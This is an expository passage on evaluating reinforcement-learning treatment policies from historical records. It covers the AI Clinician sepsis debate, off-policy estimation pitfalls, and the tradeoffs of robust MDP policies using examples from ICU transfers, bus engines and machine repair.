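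*Doubly robust* methods start from a model's prediction and correct it using the model's weighted errors on real patients. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of patients would survive on a new drug. Doctors gave the drug to a random 25 of 100 patients, and 20 of them survived. Each of the 25 has a weight of 4 because one in four patients received the drug, so the average correction is 4 × (20 − 22.5)/100 = −0.10, and the estimate becomes 80%. The method gives the right answer on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities of giving the drug are correct. But if hardly any patients received the drug, the correction is missing or very noisy.

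Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* introduced a weighted doubly robust method, which adds a little bias to reduce noise, and another method whose average squared error could be orders of magnitude smaller than existing methods'. On Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the weighted doubly robust method estimated that the learned policy would do better than the doctors'. This advantage disappeared under a weighted method that used no model, so it may have come from the model overestimating how well the learned policy would do.

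### The AI Clinician

The best-known case is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built a model with 750 states and 25 actions from 17,083 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The reward was 100 for 90-day survival and −100 for death, and the discount factor was 0.99.

They built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the stays, and evaluated each policy on the other 20% with weighted importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 scores risks the optimizer's curse, but they then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 stays from 128 other intensive-care units, which played no part in the choice.

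On those outside records, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Over a typical stay of 14 blocks, 56.9 corresponds roughly to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or still only 8% without discounting. It is hard to believe that better doses of two treatments could prevent most sepsis deaths, so the AI policy's estimate should have raised doubts about the evaluation.

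Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended. The policy would have given less fluid on average than clinicians did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

The advantage was less certain than the headline figures suggest. The researchers estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, and the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66% of them. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that the AI policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose among the other 24 actions the rest of the time. But if doctors were equally likely to give two doses, a patient who received the recommended one would still count about 2,400 times as much as a patient who received the other.

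### The critics and the replies

Gottesman and colleagues, who included the AI Clinician designers Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, showed that comparing actual and recommended doses can make almost any policy look good. They plotted mortality against the gap between the two doses and got a U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They then got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

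A few very large doses stretched the chart's scale, so most recommended doses were close to zero on it. For most patients, the gap between the recommended and actual doses was therefore roughly the actual dose. Because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, that gap mainly indicated how ill the patients were.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the 2018 paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling largely ignores the hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something else.

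Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that the AI policy can't have benefited from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. The explanation is right, but it means the method can rank an absurd policy above the doctors. The higher doses rule out only one way that patients whose treatment matched the AI policy might be unusual.

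Their other defence was that the AI Clinician recommends treatments doctors use. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This sensibly limits what the system can do, but it doesn't make it easy to evaluate. If doctors choose each recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will match the policy for three blocks in a row.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence against the original system because they used hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues also fairly objected that one patient proves little.

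The two sides also disagreed about the outside records. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended, but in the outside records a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no difference to mortality. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the MIMIC-III test set was small and that the chart averaged each patient's gaps, so one litre too much followed by one litre too little counted as a perfect match. That helps explain the discrepancy, but it also makes the chart poor evidence for the policy.

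To show that their model fitted the data, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the records. However, a model fitted by counting moves patients between states in the recorded proportions, so it reproduces the average mortality in its own data almost automatically. This match therefore shows little about what would happen under a different policy.

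They had always described the system as a proof of concept, and wrote in 2019 that it was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, again including Komorowski and Faisal, concluded that historical records are most reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments. That conclusion is consistent with the case for pessimism.

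### When the test records have the same fault

More matching patients would reduce the noise in these estimates but would not remove a fault that affects both training and test records. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found such a fault in most papers that had applied reinforcement learning to sepsis over the previous decade, including some of their own. The data were slightly misaligned in time, so the algorithm could use later events to predict earlier ones.

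For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one four-hour block. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the block's summary may then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the system may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

If the test data contain the same misalignment, a faulty policy can still score well. Researchers split their records into training and test sets for years without exposing the mistake, because preprocessing had affected both sets. In simulations, policies learned from the misaligned data gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged, while policies learned from corrected data reduced mortality by 8% to 10%.

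Missing variables cause a similar problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a test by Oberst and Sontag in a sepsis simulator. They hid the patient's glucose level and whether the patient had diabetes from the learning algorithm. Weighted importance sampling and model-based evaluation both rated the learned policy too highly, and it performed poorly when run in the simulator. Researchers can't run this check with real records, and Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can show whether the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

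Recorded outcomes can also depend on what doctors expected. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) warn of self-fulfilling prophecies, in which past decisions shape the outcomes a model learns from. If doctors stop treating patients they expect to die, the records will seem to confirm that such patients can't survive. The AI Clinician's designers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, but they had to infer withdrawal from the timing of drugs and deaths.

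Tests on historical data work better when the system only makes a prediction. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, and found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct. Records from other hospitals can expose this kind of failure because they show which patients developed sepsis, but they don't show what would have happened to the same patients on different doses.

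### Systems that pass the same test

Held-out data may also fail to distinguish systems that behave very differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification*. They trained groups of neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The networks were about equally accurate on held-out data, but their results differed on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or retina images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models similarly diverged when they scored an optimised chatbot's replies.

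Sepsis policies vary in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure four times, each time with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Policies that chose among the 25 actions at random would agree 4% of the time. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that a deep-learning method was also sensitive to random seeds, input features, the length of the time steps and the reward function.

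Designers can train several versions of a system and look for patients on whom they disagree. At most one of two conflicting recommendations can be the best treatment, but an evaluation that depends on 25 patients is unlikely to show which one. As with ensembles, comparing versions misses the errors they all share.

### Whether stated ranges contain the truth

Protective methods use ranges to allow for error, but how well this works depends on how often the ranges contain the true value. For the AI policy, half of the resampled estimates lay between 84.3 and 87.7, which looks precise. Resampling shows how the estimate would vary with other patients from the same source, but it doesn't detect a bias that every sample shares.

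In earlier tests, Mannor and colleagues' error formula and Russel and Petrik's fitted sets came close to their stated coverage only when the tests satisfied the methods' assumptions.

*(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a direct test of intervals for a policy's behaviour. Dietterich and Jesse Hostetler wanted to predict, from the starting state, a band that would contain the policy's reward at every step of a run. They ran the policy many times and used quantile regression, a standard method, to predict the band's upper and lower edges. They then corrected the band using the idea behind conformal prediction. In each further run, they measured the largest distance by which the reward left the band at any step, scaled by how much such distances usually vary at that step. A cut-off on these scaled distances determined how far to widen the band. A new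 run then stays inside the widened band with at least the promised probability.

The two tasks were controlling an invasive tree along a small river network and fighting a battle in the video game StarCraft. The uncorrected bands reached the stated coverage in none of the 16 river cases and 2 of the 16 StarCraft cases. The corrected bands reached it in all 16 river cases. On StarCraft, they reached it in 5 of 16 cases by a strict count and 14 by a more lenient one, which presumably allows for sampling error.

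The experiment supports critics of raw intervals, and it shows that designers can correct the intervals when they can run the policy. They can easily do so in a simulator, but hospital records contain no runs of a policy that nobody has used. The guarantee is also an average over starting states, so the band may fail much more often from some states than from others. Dietterich cites a theorem that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions.

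### What staged trials add

According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the AI Clinician's designers planned to begin with simulations, then run the system in two British hospital trusts in *shadow mode*, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Doctors would see the recommendations only after these two stages.

Experts can look directly for dangerous advice before patients are involved. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project in which intensive-care experts defined safety rules and researchers compared how often the system and human doctors would have broken them. The researchers then changed the reward in training to make the system safer. Such rules can catch an obviously wrong dose without any estimate of its effect on survival, but they miss errors that nobody thought to write a rule for.

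Shadow mode tests whether the software works with live data and current patients. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists its aims as operational robustness and technical reliability, and doctors also assess the system. Shadow mode can reveal distribution shift or a missing measurement. But the duty doctors still choose every treatment, so the new data does little to relieve the shortage of patients whose treatment matched the software's recommendations.

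New data can help even without labels. Dietterich's group developed a way to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs that an anomaly detector misses. Suppose 10% of inputs in shadow mode are of a new kind, and 95% of familiar inputs but only 88% of all inputs score below the alarm threshold. Familiar inputs account for 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 points of the 88. The other 2.5 points must come from the new inputs, so the detector misses a quarter of them. Guaranteeing that this estimate is accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 315,000 familiar inputs and as many from the new setting. Designers also have to know or estimate the share of new inputs, which generally can't be determined from the data.

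Off-policy evaluation normally assumes that doctors follow the policy exactly, so even a perfect estimate of the policy's value could be wrong about the effect of installing the system. Tests with doctors show how they respond to advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* placed doctors in a simulated ward and gave them some unsafe recommendations. It describes a dilemma in which a system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something unexpected, so doctors have to judge whether an unexpected recommendation is helpful or harmful. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares physicians' actual choices with a simulation in which they always accept the advice. It also tracks whether they choose the plans the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses or something else.

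The AI Clinician has run only in shadow mode. A 2026 copy of the registry entry for the next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, lists it as not yet enrolling. The study would run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with an estimated 64 participants, to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. Eight years after the original claim, no trial has measured the policy's effect on survival. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective.

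Other sepsis systems have reached patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on TREWS, a warning system studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This evidence comes from real use, but response times weren't randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

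A randomised trial removes that doubt because chance decides which patients' doctors see the advice. If the doctors follow the advice, the trial also supplies outcomes for treatments they had rarely used. If the AI Clinician halved a mortality of 17%, a trial with about 240 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 15%, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group. A trial can start small and stop early if patients do worse, which limits the harm from a bad policy.

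Even a successful trial can miss rare dangers. If the system's advice killed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 79% chance of no such death in a group of 240. The policy may also stop working a year later if treatment standards change, as Gottesman and colleagues warned, so hospitals would have to keep checking its results after the trial.

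## What caution costs and when it pays

A hospital that adopts a policy before any trial has tested it can't know how wrong the estimates are. A robust policy may save lives if the estimates are badly wrong, but if they are right, patients do worse than they would have under the plug-in policy.

Let P̂ be the nominal transition probabilities and 𝒫 the uncertainty set. The *loss* from caution is what the robust policy gives up if the estimates are right:

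L = R(π_plug-in, P̂) − R(π_robust, P̂).

The *gain* is the improvement in the worst case, where each minimum is over all P in 𝒫:

G = min R(π_robust, P) − min R(π_plug-in, P).

Neither L nor G can be negative, because the plug-in policy is the best one for P̂ and the robust policy has the best worst case. Comparing only worst cases will therefore never favour the plug-in policy, and comparing only nominal values will never favour the robust one. It is more useful to know how large L and G are, and how both policies perform when the truth lies between P̂ and the worst case.

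L and G also give a rough test for when to choose the robust policy. The test assumes that either the estimates are exactly right or the truth is the worst case for the plug-in policy. In that worst case the robust policy is better by at least G, so it is better on average whenever the worst case has a probability above L/(L + G). In the three-state example with 20 records and a shared p, tossing a coin instead of always taking action 1 gives L = 0.24 and G = 0.75, so a worst-case probability of about 24% is enough to justify the coin toss.

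### The budget of uncertainty

The loss depends heavily on how designers build the uncertainty set. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed a way to reduce it in linear programs. An ordinary robust constraint assumes that every uncertain coefficient takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let only Γ of the coefficients do so, and called Γ the *budget of uncertainty*. If the total weight Σ aᵢxᵢ may not exceed b, and each aᵢ could be wrong by up to δᵢ, the constraint becomes

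Σ aᵢxᵢ + (the largest sum of δᵢ|xᵢ| over any Γ coefficients) ≤ b.

Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal constraint, and setting it to n, the number of uncertain coefficients, gives the full worst case.

More than Γ coefficients may turn out to be wrong, but the plan will usually still work because some errors offset others. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

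e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

The budget therefore only has to grow with the square root of n. A sharper bound on the probability is roughly 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this bound, keeping the probability below 1% requires a budget of about 24 for 100 coefficients and 105 for 2,000.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a packing problem. The planner chooses the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000, but each item's weight may be off by up to 10%.

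| Budget Γ | Limit on the probability of overloading | Value of the best selection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.6% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 82 | 5 in a billion | 5,408 | 3.3% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.5% removes nearly all of the risk. Complete protection requires giving up another 4% to guard against something that happens less than once in 170 cases.

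These probabilities depend on the errors being independent. If the planner's scale reads 10% too low, every item is heavier than recorded, and a selection with a budget of 36.8 will exceed the limit. The budget must also suit the number of items selected. If the best selection contained only 30 items, a budget of 34 would guard against all 30 reaching their maximum weight at once, which is the full worst case.

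### Machine repair and drug doses

Designers can use the same idea in an MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) compares plug-in and robust policies on two small models. In the first, which has a discount factor of 0.8, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out in eight stages. In the second, which has a discount factor of 0.95, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient with five possible states of health, plus death. Higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive.

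Goyal and Grand-Clement assumed that each probability could be wrong by up to τ, and used a budget to limit the total error. They built one uncertainty set from shared factors, which link the errors in different states, and one s-rectangular set, which does not link them. The table shows the results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the plug-in policy is worth 100 if the estimates are right.

| Model and uncertainty set | Plug-in policy's worst case | Loss from caution | Gain in the worst case | L/(L + G) |
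|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, linked errors | 90.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Machine, separate errors | 85.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 65% |
| Patient, linked errors | 35.6 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Patient, separate errors | 31.5 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 59% |

Goyal and Grand-Clement found that, for the machine with linked errors, the robust policy was identical to the plug-in policy at every τ they tried, and they acknowledge that robustness may be unnecessary there. In the other three cases, the loss from caution is larger than the gain. By the rough test, a doctor would need to think the worst case more likely than not before being sure that caution is worthwhile.

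They also tested the policies on 10,000 sets of transition probabilities drawn at random within τ of the estimates, and the s-rectangular robust policy's extra caution lowered its average value. For the machine with τ = 0.09, it averaged 95.8, compared with 97.6 for the plug-in policy. For the patient with τ = 0.05, it averaged 74.5, compared with 82.1 for the linked robust policy, which matched the plug-in policy's nominal and worst-case values.

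These are calculations on invented or simplified models. Some of the next comparisons use real records, but all their results come from simulation, so none of them shows a robust policy's gain on actual patients, buses or machines.

### Transfers to intensive care

Patients who suddenly deteriorate on an ordinary hospital ward often do worse than those who go to intensive care earlier, but early transfers use scarce beds. In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) used data from 174,632 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California to study when to transfer patients. A severity score, updated every six hours, placed each patient in one of ten groups.

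With so much data, the 95% margins for the transition probabilities were only about 0.0001 to 0.001. Even so, the robust policy transfers patients in group 5 as well as those in group 6 or above, whom the plug-in policy already transfers. Adding group 5 raises the share of patients transferred early in the simulated hospital from 10.2% to 27.1%.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the robust policy transfers at least as many patients as the plug-in policy. This is because their model treats the outcome of an early transfer as known and only the course of illness on the ward as uncertain. If they had also treated the outcome of a transfer as uncertain, the robust policy might have kept more patients on the ward than the plug-in policy.

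They then simulated the whole hospital under the worst-case probabilities. Mortality was 18% to 23% above its nominal level with the smallest uncertainty set, and 40% to 50% above it with the two larger sets. Such small errors can matter because some of the probabilities are also tiny. For example, the estimated chance of jumping from group 3 to group 9 in six hours is 0.0007, so an error of 0.0007 would double it.

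When Grand-Clément and colleagues instead drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the 95% margins, mortality changed by 3.8% on average and by 8.8% at most. They conclude that such random checks can make a hospital too optimistic. But the worst case requires many estimates to be wrong in the harmful direction at once, which they consider unlikely in practice for the rectangular set. The large increases in mortality also occurred at every threshold, so a different transfer policy would not have avoided most of the harm.

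The study also shows that, although caution about a patient's outcome leads to more transfers, caution about filling beds leads to fewer. Suppose managers want the lowest mortality they can get without filling more than 72% of intensive-care beds on average. On the nominal model, they would transfer groups 5 and above. Under the worst case in the smallest set, that policy fills 74.0% of beds, so cautious managers would transfer only groups 6 and above, which fills 71.9%.

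### Replacing engines and machine parts

Caution can also mean leaving a worn engine in place. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021) studied a classic economics problem in which the manager of a bus fleet decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine. They used 4,292 monthly mileage records from 37 buses. They also raised the maintenance and replacement costs above the original estimates, because mileage would otherwise have had little effect on the decision. The example therefore shows what caution can do when the uncertain numbers matter, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

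The uncertainty sets are Kullback–Leibler balls with a confidence level ω, where ω = 0 gives the plug-in policy. Blesch and Eisenhauer estimated a single mileage distribution from all the records, but sized the sets as if the estimate at each mileage level used only 55 records, the average per level. This makes the sets much wider than the error in the pooled estimate justifies. Buses covered more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of recorded months, compared with 2.5% in the worst case at 95% confidence.

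At 75,000 miles, the plug-in policy replaces the engine with a probability of 75%, and the robust policy with a probability of 57%. These are probabilities because the decision also depends on signs of wear that the model treats as random. If buses cover more miles each month, a new engine also wears out sooner, so replacement is worth less.

When mileage followed the worst case at 95% confidence, the plug-in policy performed about 14% worse than the manager would have expected. That 14% does not measure the gain from caution, because higher mileage raises costs under any policy. The plug-in policy remained better when errors were mild, and the robust policy built for 95% confidence did better only once actual mileage was about as bad as the worst case at 50% confidence.

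In *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*, Shahri Majarshin, Marandi and colleagues studied a machine that depends on one critical part. An engineer inspects the part monthly for 30 months. Replacing it costs 17, and running the machine with a failed part costs 36 a month. The researchers generated 3,000 artificial observations, computed the policies from them, and evaluated each policy under the true probabilities.

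For a fragile part, which fails within about two months on average, one type of robust policy cost 6% more than the plug-in policy but reduced the standard deviation of the total cost by about 70%. That looks worthwhile for anyone who wants to avoid surprises, though some of the reduction comes from leaving the machine broken, which is expensive but very predictable. The robust policies replaced the part less often than the plug-in policy, and the most cautious ones never replaced it.

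When the data made the fragile part seem to last 10% longer than it did, robust policies were generally cheaper than the plug-in policy, though not at confidence levels above 90%. For a moderately durable part, the most cautious policy cost 8% more when the data were accurate, but reduced the standard deviation by 11%. When the data were inaccurate, the policies differed by less than 0.8%. For a sturdy part, the choice of policy made no noticeable difference.

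As the number of observations rose to 50,000, all the policies converged. Convergence is desirable when the data are accurate, because little uncertainty remains. When the data are biased, the uncertainty set shrinks around the wrong numbers and no longer protects against the error, which remains.

Allowing for too much error can also stop a system from doing its job. IEEE Spectrum's *To Learn To Deal With Uncertainty, This AI Plays Pong* describes CARRL, an MIT algorithm that considers every measurement a sensor could plausibly have produced and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. CARRL deals with errors in current observations rather than in parameters estimated from past data, but the tradeoff is similar. In simulated tests, it helped systems cope with noisy measurements. When the researchers allowed for too much error in a collision-avoidance task, the moving agent avoided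 its goal as well as the obstacle.

### The cost in data

A robust policy still requires estimates of the nominal model, so designers need to know whether robustness increases the data they must collect. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found that whether it does depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they assume the same number of simulated samples for every state and action. They also assume an (s,a)-rectangular set whose size σ the designer fixes in advance. They seek a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable.

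For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues' requirement for ordinary learning was about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per state–action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose that the adversary may move up to σ of the probability from some next states to others, which corresponds to an L1 ball of radius 2σ. For small enough ε, the number of samples is then about

(1/((1 − γ)²ε²)) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }.

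This is never more than ordinary learning takes. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times less.

Robust learning can be easier because the adversary makes the values of different states more alike. From any state, it can send the process to the worst state with probability σ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of the best and worst states can then differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), which is about 9 in this case, compared with up to 100 without the adversary. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore matter less. The learner needs less data to find a nearly optimal robust policy, but that policy may not be nearly optimal for the true MDP.

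The result reverses for sets based on the *chi-squared divergence*, Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂, which measures each change relative to the estimated probability. When σ is about 1, robust learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. Such a set lets the adversary make rare events much more likely. With σ = 1 and two possible outcomes, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, but it cannot raise a probability of 0. The robust value therefore depends on whether an event is very rare or impossible, and distinguishing the two takes thousands of samples.

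Other results vary with the method and the goal. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a sample requirement that matches the lower limit for ordinary learning, except in how it depends on the number of steps. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, by Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), studies a method that learns action values without first estimating the transition probabilities. Its upper limit on the samples needed grows by a factor of 64 each time the smallest non-zero transition probability halves, although the true requirement may be much lower.

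Chen, Wang and Si (2025) proved the first such guarantee for the long-run average reward of systems that run indefinitely, in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee requires a small enough uncertainty set. It also requires the starting state's influence to fade eventually under the nominal model, which excludes systems that can suffer permanent damage a good policy would avoid.

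### Conditions that favour caution

Caution helps only if some other action is less exposed to the error. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's model of a patient, errors of up to 0.09 could reduce the plug-in policy's value by almost two-thirds, but the policy robust to linked errors recovered less than one point of that loss. A severe worst case is therefore a good reason to choose a robust policy only if the policy improves it. Better data, or a new option such as a safer drug, may help more.

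Caution is more valuable when data is scarce, as long as the records still give some guidance. In the sepsis example, the robust policy chose the better-documented treatment, whose estimated survival was only 0.06 lower. When every action has few records, a robust policy has little basis for choosing among them.

The case for caution is stronger when harm is irreversible. With errors of up to 0.05 and linked states, the plug-in policy's worst case was 94 for the machine and 50 for the patient. An operator can repair a machine, but a patient who dies earns no further reward. The patient model also has a higher discount factor, so its longer horizon explains part of the difference.

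Over a longer horizon, a small error can do more damage, but the excess caution from a rectangular uncertainty set also builds up.

When the choices are discrete, the performance lost to caution changes in jumps. In the patient model with linked errors, the robust policy lost nothing at τ = 0.05 and 7.1 points at both 0.07 and 0.09. A slightly larger uncertainty set can therefore change the treatment of a whole group of patients, or change nothing. Lam's theorem that the usual modifications don't improve decisions in large samples assumes that decisions vary smoothly, so caution could help more when choices are discrete. Even then, the benefit is small if the competing actions are nearly tied.

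### Who should set the level

Many designers choose a 95% uncertainty set by habit, without considering how serious an error would be or who would suffer from it.

Blesch and Eisenhauer treated the confidence level as something to optimise. They considered many possible mileage distributions, simulated 100 samples of 55 records from each, and computed the average performance of policies with different levels of ω. The best level depended on the goal:

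| Goal | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Highest performance under the least favourable distribution | 0.36 |
| Smallest shortfall from the best possible performance, in the worst case | 0.1 |
| Highest average performance, with all distributions equally likely | 0 (the plug-in policy) |

Even a manager who cared only about the worst-case distribution would choose a confidence level far below 95%. One likely reason is that the same mileage distribution applies to every bus, while the rectangular set allows a different one at each mileage level, so even a small set gives a lot of protection.

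The three-state example shows why it matters that they averaged over samples. Suppose a designer tosses a coin whenever the 95% interval for p includes one half, and otherwise takes the better-looking action. If p is 0.4, this rule loses 0.41 on average over all possible samples of 20 records, compared with 0.18 for the plug-in policy. The plug-in policy does at least as well on average for every p, because the better-looking action is more likely to be the better one. But the coin toss limits the damage from an unlucky sample. The plug-in policy loses 0.95 in the 19% of cases where it picks the wrong action, while the cautious rule almost never loses more than 0.47.

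Statistics alone can't determine whether that protection is worth a higher average loss. Engineers can calculate L and G for a range of uncertainty sets and show where the recommended action changes, but whoever is accountable for the harm should choose among the sets. A bus company that pays for both early replacements and breakdowns can reasonably decide for itself. In a hospital, patients bear most of the harm, so the software developer should not set the level of caution alone. Doctors and regulators need to decide which outcomes to protect, and patients should have a say in how much average benefit to give up in return.

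Decision makers should set the level of caution before they see which action it leads to. In the sepsis example, the choice of treatment depended on the criterion, so anyone who already prefers one of the two treatments could find a level of caution that supports it.
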